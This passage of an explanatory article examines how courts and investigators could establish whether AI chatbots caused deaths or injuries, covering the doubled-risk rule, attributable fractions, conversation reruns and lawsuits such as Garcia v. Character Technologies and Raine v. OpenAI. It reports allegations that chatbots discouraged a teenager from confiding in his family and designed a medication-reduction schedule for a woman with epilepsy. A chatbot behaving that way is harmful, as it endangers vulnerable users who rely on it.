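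Causal machine learning can estimate such differences from many characteristics at once, but it still needs assumptions. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) develops more precise estimators of PN, but they require either that the exposure protects nobody or that a conditional independence assumption holds. Both assumptions may fail, according to the paper. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses incomplete knowledge of how the variables affect one another to narrow the limits.

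### The doubled-risk rule

In most civil cases, a claimant must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If the relative risk is above 2, the simple formula gives a PN above 50%, so some courts have treated a doubled risk as sufficient. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer* quotes this reasoning from *Cook v. United States* (1982), a case about people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after swine flu vaccination.

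Other courts have been less willing to use such a rule. Schachtman Law's list includes a 1999 appeal decision that rejected a trial court's "doubling dose" analysis in litigation over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for American judges, explains that epidemiology addresses general causation, not the cause of an individual's disease.

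Tian and Pearl point out that, without confounding, PN must exceed 50% if the relative risk exceeds 2. But Dawid and Musio warn that a relative risk below 2 doesn't show that PN is below 50%, because the exposure may also protect some people.

With confounding, the rule can hold a harmless product responsible. If 22% of the invented chatbot's users were vulnerable instead of 20%, its users would have 2,980 crises and the relative risk would be 2.06. Every user who had a crisis would pass the test, even though the chatbot had harmed none of them. A strict cut-off can also clear a harmful product. If a chatbot had a true relative risk of 1.9 and protected nobody, it would have caused 47% of its users' crises, but every claimant who relied on the relative risk alone would lose.

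Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, raise a different objection, that the simple formula misses people who would have become ill during the study period anyway but became ill sooner because of the exposure. It estimates only the share of "excess" cases, those that would not have occurred in that period without the exposure.

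Greenland and Robins imagine a group of former military personnel exposed to radiation in a nuclear test. Over the next 20 years, 24 develop leukaemia, compared with 18 who would have done so without the radiation. The excess fraction is 6/24, or 25%. If the radiation caused six leukaemias and had no effect on the others, 25% is also the share of cases to which it contributed. But the radiation might instead have brought every case forward by five years. Six people who would have fallen ill after the 20 years would then fall ill during them, and the radiation would have contributed to all 24 cases. Both explanations give the same totals, and Greenland and Robins say only strong biological assumptions can distinguish them.

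A chatbot might similarly bring on a breakdown in March that would otherwise have come in October. The number of breakdowns that year would not change, so the relative risk would be 1 and the excess fraction zero. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts count an exposure as a cause if the harm would otherwise have happened later. A claimant could therefore have a valid case that the yearly totals don't support, although the seven-month difference might affect the compensation.

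### Evidence from the individual case

Records of one person's use can provide information that group data lack. A chat transcript can establish what the person asked, how the chatbot answered and whether the trouble began before the first conversation. It may rule out a suspected cause, for instance if the person never opened the message containing it. It may also strengthen the case that the chatbot contributed to the harm if the person followed its unusual instructions exactly. But a transcript can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. A person who tells it "you are the only one I can talk to" might otherwise have found somebody else, or nobody.

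System logs can record the model version, the system prompt and any stored memories the chatbot used, as well as whether a safety filter detected a problem and what the company's software did next. With these details, investigators could rerun the conversation on the same version. They would need to rerun it many times because chatbots can give different answers to the same message.

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 50 of 100 reruns, and in 5 of 100 after the company corrects a fault. By the same formula, there is at least a 90% chance that the corrected version would not have given the answer the user received. But if there is a 50% chance that the user would have come to harm even without that answer, the probability that the fault caused the harm could be as low as 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. (This assumes that the fault could cause harm only through that answer, and that the two events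 are independent.) More reruns would make the 90% figure more precise, but not the 50% figure.

Investigators could also replace the suspected answer with a safer one and continue the conversation to test whether one bad answer led the chatbot to give others. Someone would have to play the user, though, and neither an actor nor another language model can show how the real person would have responded. Researchers can't ethically give dangerous answers to distressed volunteers to find out.

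Reruns are much more informative when the system's decision is the harm. If a program wrongly rejects a benefit claim and no human reviews the decision, investigators can correct the suspected fault and resubmit the same claim. If the program now approves it, they have almost fully answered whether the harm would have happened without the fault.

All these tests require the company to have kept the old version and its settings. They also require investigators to decide what "without the deployment" means. Dawid and Musio ask whether a patient who took 80 mg of Lipitor should be compared with someone who took none or someone who took 40 mg. In a chatbot case, the alternative could be no chatbot, the same chatbot without a recent update, or the same conversation with one answer changed. A relative risk that compares users with non-users is relevant only when the alternative is no chatbot.

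### The chatbot lawsuits

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Her complaint quoted his conversations with a chatbot character, including messages from shortly before his death. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) follows the case through the court's records. At first, the defendants mainly made legal arguments: that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred all the claims, and that the app was not a product under liability law.

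In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. To show that a lack of age checks caused her son's death, Garcia would have needed evidence that he would have lived if the app had checked his age. He might have lied about his age or used another chatbot, and an average effect of using Character.AI would not show whether he would have done either.

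No court decided the question. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, and on 15 October Garcia and her fellow plaintiff dismissed the case permanently. The terms are not in the court's records. A settlement does not establish causation, since a company may pay to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, and a family may accept because it could lose. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, which could make it harder for other investigators to obtain old versions of its models.

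In *Raine v. OpenAI*, both sides rely on the same chat history. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in a California court in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content but never ended a conversation. In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

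Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been in danger even without ChatGPT, but they could also have made him more susceptible to a harmful answer, so they don't necessarily favour OpenAI. In the example where the chatbot doubles the risk for vulnerable people only, vulnerable users have the higher probability of causation. The flagged messages are evidence that OpenAI could have intervened, but they don't show whether ending the conversations would have saved him.

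Population studies can't resolve this dispute either, because none has isolated the effect of one version of a commercial chatbot on suicide. Moen reports that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, so none had found OpenAI liable in the Raine case.

In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October. Moen says the states are suing under consumer-protection law. Such claims generally concern how a company designed and described its product, so a state may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

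One of the private suits involves a more specific chain of events. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. Pharmacy records and blood tests could help show whether she followed the schedule, and doctors could assess whether the reduction led to her death. The transcript might also show whether she had decided to stop the medication before she asked ChatGPT.
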